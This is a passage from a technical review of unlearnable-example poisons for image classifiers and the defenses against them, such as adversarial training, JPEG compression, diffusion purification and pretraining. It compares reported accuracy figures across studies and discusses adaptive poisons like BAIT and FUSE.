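| Game-theoretic | 84.37 | 83.10 | 85.39 | 86.96 | 86.63 | 90.58 |
| Robust error-minimizing | 85.99 | 82.59 | 69.63 | 29.61 | 86.28 | 86.38 |
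| Stable error-minimizing | 85.99 | 81.86 | 70.53 | 23.72 | 87.30 | 88.55 |
| MI-UE | 70.56 | 81.35 | 67.14 | 19.29 | 86.18 | 84.86 |

Both purifiers beat adversarial training on all eight poisons, though sometimes narrowly. The autoencoder lowers accuracy on clean data by only about one point. On MI-UE, the poison that collapses each class's features, each purifier beats adversarial training by at least 14 points, and even compression beats it by 11.

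Projection is excellent against some poisons and useless against others. Robust error-minimizing noise shows part of the reason. Zhu, Yu and Gao found that a linear model could fit only 78% of the pictures that carry this noise, so removing linear directions leaves most of such a cue in place. UEraser has a milder form of the same weakness and loses more than 20 points on the three poisons that projection handles worst.

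A defender who can try the method in every column and has clean pictures for validation reaches at least 86% accuracy on every poison in the table. MI-UE therefore lowers this defender's accuracy by about 8 points, compared with 24 under adversarial training alone.

The table's compression figures are better supported than its UEraser figures. Zhu, Yu and Gao tested compression on five of the same poisons, and their results are within five points of the table. Their results for UEraser differ by up to 17 points, with 75.96% on the transferable poison against 92.60% in the table. They also tested two poisons that the table leaves out, entangled features and the error-maximizing poison. On entangled features, compression reached 77.02%, better than adversarial training (73.61%) but worse than training on the poisoned pictures with no defense (83.10%). On the error-maximizing poison, compression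 and adversarial training both reached about 84%, while UEraser reached only 47.46%.

A diffusion purifier depends on a model already trained on similar clean images. If that model's training data included the clean originals of the poisoned images, the diffusion figures would overstate how well the defense works.

Zhu and colleagues also varied the JPEG quality setting from 6 to 30, where lower settings compress more. As quality increased, accuracy on clean data rose from 78.52% to 88.17%. Accuracy against MI-UE rose from 77.55% to about 85% at quality 20, then levelled off. The heavy compression used in many tests is therefore stronger than these poisons require.

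### Cheaper and more automatic versions

Zhu, Yu and Gao also tried to get the benefit of adversarial training with much less computation. They adversarially train only a two-layer network, use it once to compute a fixed perturbation for each picture, and then train the real network normally on the perturbed pictures with strong random cropping, colour changes and greyscale conversion. Computing the perturbations on the small network was more than three times faster than on a ResNet-18. The method beat adversarial training on five of eight poisons, with 88.01% accuracy against 84.00% on error-minimizing noise, but reached only 61.19% on the error-maximizing poison. On error-minimizing noise, the perturbations alone gave 10.72% and the augmentation alone 75.62%, so both parts are needed.

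The transformations in UEraser were chosen by hand. Dang, Sura and Xiong (2026), in *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets*, instead use a gradient search to choose from up to 18 transformations. They first train a surrogate network on the poisoned data until it relies on the false cue. They then adjust the mix of transformations to raise the surrogate's loss as far as possible, with penalties that keep the pictures recognizable. Because the surrogate relies on the cue, the mix that raises its loss most should also damage the cue most.

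The search beat random choice from the same 18 transformations when the defender ran it on the poison being defended against, by 80.0% to 77.29% on error-minimizing noise and by 85.88% to 80.28% on NTGA. The mixes it found transferred poorly to other poisons. One found on error-minimizing noise gave 22.10% on autoregressive noise, where random choice gave 48.01%. UEraser's three hand-picked transformations beat the search on all six poisons, with 83.88% on error-minimizing noise and 89.36% on autoregressive noise.

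UEraser also lengthens training, which Dang and colleagues put at 200 epochs with it and 30 without it. Its accuracy depends on the order of the transformations, ranging from 69.24% to 83.88% on error-minimizing noise.

These alternatives all end in standard training, so none of them makes a network robust to attacks at test time. Anyone who needs that robustness still has to train adversarially, perhaps with a larger perturbation budget to counter hypocritical perturbations.

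### Starting from a pretrained network

Nearly all the experiments so far start from random parameters, but people who build image classifiers often start from a network already trained on a large dataset and adjust it to their own task. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Priors Backfire*, found that starting from a pretrained network weakens many poisons without any other defense. They continued training all the layers of an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 on poisoned data. The figures are clean accuracy in percent.

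| Poison | CIFAR-10, from scratch | CIFAR-10, pretrained | SVHN, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 84.10 | 90.96 |
| Error-minimizing | 16.42 | 61.82 | 37.55 |
| Transferable | 10.67 | 82.72 | 41.15 |
| Robust error-minimizing | 15.18 | 74.46 | 76.45 |
| Random separable patterns | 13.54 | 54.20 | 38.91 |
| Game-theoretic | 13.25 | 23.17 | 39.68 |
| BAIT | 10.18 | 14.40 | 14.37 |

A pretrained network already has features for animals and vehicles, so the false cue is no longer so much easier to learn than the real content. As Li and colleagues replaced more of the pretrained layers with random ones, accuracy on the poisoned data fell further. Pretraining also protects less well on SVHN for most poisons, perhaps because features learned from ImageNet photos are less useful for recognizing house numbers.

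Pretraining is a partial defense at best. The clean baseline of 84.10% is ten points below what training from scratch usually gives, so using a pretrained network this way loses about as much accuracy as adversarial training at 8/255. Larger pretrained networks do better, with vision transformers keeping over 90% accuracy on the transferable poison.

BAIT, in the last row, is Li and colleagues' own poison, which they designed for this case. It uses one perturbation $\delta^j$ for each class $j$ and alternates between two steps. In the inner step, a pretrained source model learns to give each perturbed picture its correct label. In the outer step, the poisoner puts the perturbation of class $j$ on pictures from a different class $i$ and adjusts it until the model answers $j$:

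$$\min_{\delta} \; \mathbb{E}\big[L(f_\theta(x^i + \delta^j),\, y^j)\big] \quad \text{where} \quad \theta \in \arg\min_\theta \mathbb{E}\big[L(f_\theta(x^i+\delta^i),\, y^i)\big].$$

To make a pretrained network classify a picture of a dog as a truck, a perturbation has to outweigh what the network has learned about dogs. Ordinary error-minimizing noise only has to be consistent with the image's content, so it doesn't have to override that content. Li and colleagues found that using a pretrained source model was not enough to fix the older poisons. Error-minimizing noise still left 59.84% accuracy, and the robust version left 56.08%.

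BAIT adds the same perturbation to every example in a class, which is probably a weakness because orthogonal projection removes fixed patterns like these ten. Theorem 1 also applies to BAIT at a training budget of 8/255.

### When only part of the data is poisoned

The right baseline for a model trained on a mixture of clean and poisoned pictures is a model trained on the clean pictures alone. Comparing it with a model trained on a fully clean dataset counts the loss from having fewer clean pictures as damage from the poison. A data owner only needs the mixture to do no better than the clean pictures alone, while a saboteur needs it to do worse.

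Fu and colleagues ran this comparison for robust error-minimizing noise on CIFAR-10, with a poison budget of 8/255. The table gives the clean accuracy, in percent, of a ResNet-18 under adversarial training.

| Share poisoned | Clean part alone, 2/255 | Mixture, 2/255 | Clean part alone, 4/255 | Mixture, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 91.30 | 92.36 | 88.17 | 89.60 |
| 40% | 90.31 | 90.22 | 86.76 | 89.34 |
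| 60% | 88.65 | 88.45 | 85.07 | 89.61 |
| 80% | 83.37 | 82.98 | 79.41 | 88.09 |
| 100% | – | 30.69 | – | 48.16 |

At 2/255, with 80% of the pictures poisoned, accuracy is nine points below fully clean training (92.37%), and nearly all of that drop comes from having a fifth as many clean pictures. Once 40% or more of the pictures are poisoned, the poisoned ones add nothing to accuracy, so the protection works. At 4/255 the protection fails when some of the pictures are clean. Accuracy is 48.16% when every picture is poisoned but 88.09% when a fifth are clean, and the poisoned pictures add almost nine points to the scraper's accuracy. Clean pictures don't carry the cue, so the network has to learn some real content to classify them, and at 4/255 the cue is presumably too weak to stop it from using that content on every picture.

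Error-maximizing poisons are even less effective when mixed with clean data. When Tao and colleagues perturbed 90% of CIFAR-10 this way and trained adversarially at 8/255, robust accuracy was 48.33%, compared with 30.65% from the clean 10% alone and 50.63% from fully clean data.

Yu and Sakuma (2025), in *Beyond Full Poisoning*, designed a poison specifically for mixtures. They train two copies of a network side by side. One copy, the destination model, sees some clean pictures along with the owner's pictures under random wrong labels, so it ends up inaccurate. The other sees the same clean pictures along with the owner's pictures under correct labels, but perturbed. After each training step they adjust the perturbations to reduce the distance

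$$\frac{\|\theta^{\mathrm{des}}_{t+1} - \theta_{t+1}\|^2}{\|\theta^{\mathrm{des}}_{t+1} - \theta^{\mathrm{des}}_{t}\|^2},$$

where $\theta^{\mathrm{des}}$ is the destination model's parameters and $\theta$ is the other copy's. The perturbed pictures thereby push a network in roughly the direction that mislabelled ones would.

With 80% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, Yu and Sakuma's poison cut the accuracy of standard training to 57.8%, while seven older poisons left it between 86% and 94%. Yu and Sakuma compare their figure with 94.1% from fully clean data, which overstates the effect because only a fifth of their data was clean. Huang and colleagues got 84.30% from a clean fifth of CIFAR-10 alone, so a fairer estimate is that the poisoned images lowered accuracy by about 26 points. This required a poison budget of 25/255, about three times the usual 8/255. At 8/255, accuracy with 80% poisoned was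 90.9%, higher than with the clean fifth alone, so the poisoned images helped. Of the poisons covered here, only the Bayes-error poison did comparable damage to a partly poisoned dataset at the usual budget.

Adversarial training raised accuracy only from 57.8% to 65.4%, and orthogonal projection lowered it to 48.9%. To get the guarantee of Theorem 1, the defender would have to train adversarially at 25/255, where accuracy is poor even without poison. Keeping the sources apart worked. Yu and Sakuma trained one network on each source and tested it on clean pictures. A network trained only on poisoned pictures does very badly, so this identified the poisoned source every time. The method requires a separate training run for each source, and the defender has to throw the poisoned pictures away, which a data owner would count as success.

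### Poisons designed against the rivals

Poisoners have focused much less on the purifiers and compression than on adversarial training, so the good results above are mostly against poisons that weren't designed to resist these defenses.

Test-time attacks set a discouraging precedent for compression defenses. *Keep It Real* (2025) recounts how researchers first presented JPEG compression as a very effective defense against adversarial examples, until Shin and Song bypassed it entirely by making the compression step differentiable. The paper treats this as a lesson in how to test a defense. A poisoner could also adapt to compression by including it in the source model's training, as Fu and colleagues did with random crops.

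Results from two recent poisons suggest this would work, at least in part. BAIT held an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 to 27.48% accuracy at JPEG quality 20, while the five older poisons in that test left it between 68% and 78%. BAIT failed only at quality 10, where accuracy reached 68.08%, compared with 73.95% on clean pictures that Li and colleagues compressed the same way.

The other is FUSE. Cai, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, observed that removing the fine detail from poisoned pictures with a low-pass filter undoes several poisons, because their effect sits mostly in the high frequencies. Their method deletes a random band of frequencies from the poisoned picture at each step of the poisoner's training, and requires the rest to carry the cue by itself:

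$$L_{\mathrm{CE}}\Big(f\big(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(M \odot \mathcal{F}(x+\delta))\big),\, y\Big) - H(\delta).$$

$\mathcal{F}$ is the Fourier transform, which splits a picture into frequencies, and $M$ is the random mask. The entropy $H(\delta)$ is larger when the noise spreads its energy more evenly across frequencies, so lowering the expression discourages noise concentrated in one band. A network trained on FUSE pictures after low-pass filtering still did about as badly as guessing, while three older poisons lost most of their effect. JPEG also mainly filters out fine detail, so this noise ought to be harder to remove by compression.

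Diffusion purification may be harder for poisons to withstand than JPEG compression. *DP^2-VL* (2026) describes a protection for photo collections against people who adapt vision-language models to them. The protection kept part of its effect under JPEG compression, but diffusion purification weakened it noticeably more. Extra purification steps brought little further gain, possibly because they also destroy the photos' real content.

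Dang and colleagues argue that a defender who searches for transformations by gradient can respond to an adaptive poisoner. If the poisoner makes the cue survive greyscale, for example, greyscale no longer raises the surrogate's loss, and the search moves to a transformation the poisoner didn't anticipate. They haven't tested this, but the argument has some force because the defender acts last and can combine methods.

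The competing defenses also have no equivalent of Theorem 1, so there is no proven limit, even a loose one, on how far a poison designed against them could lower accuracy.
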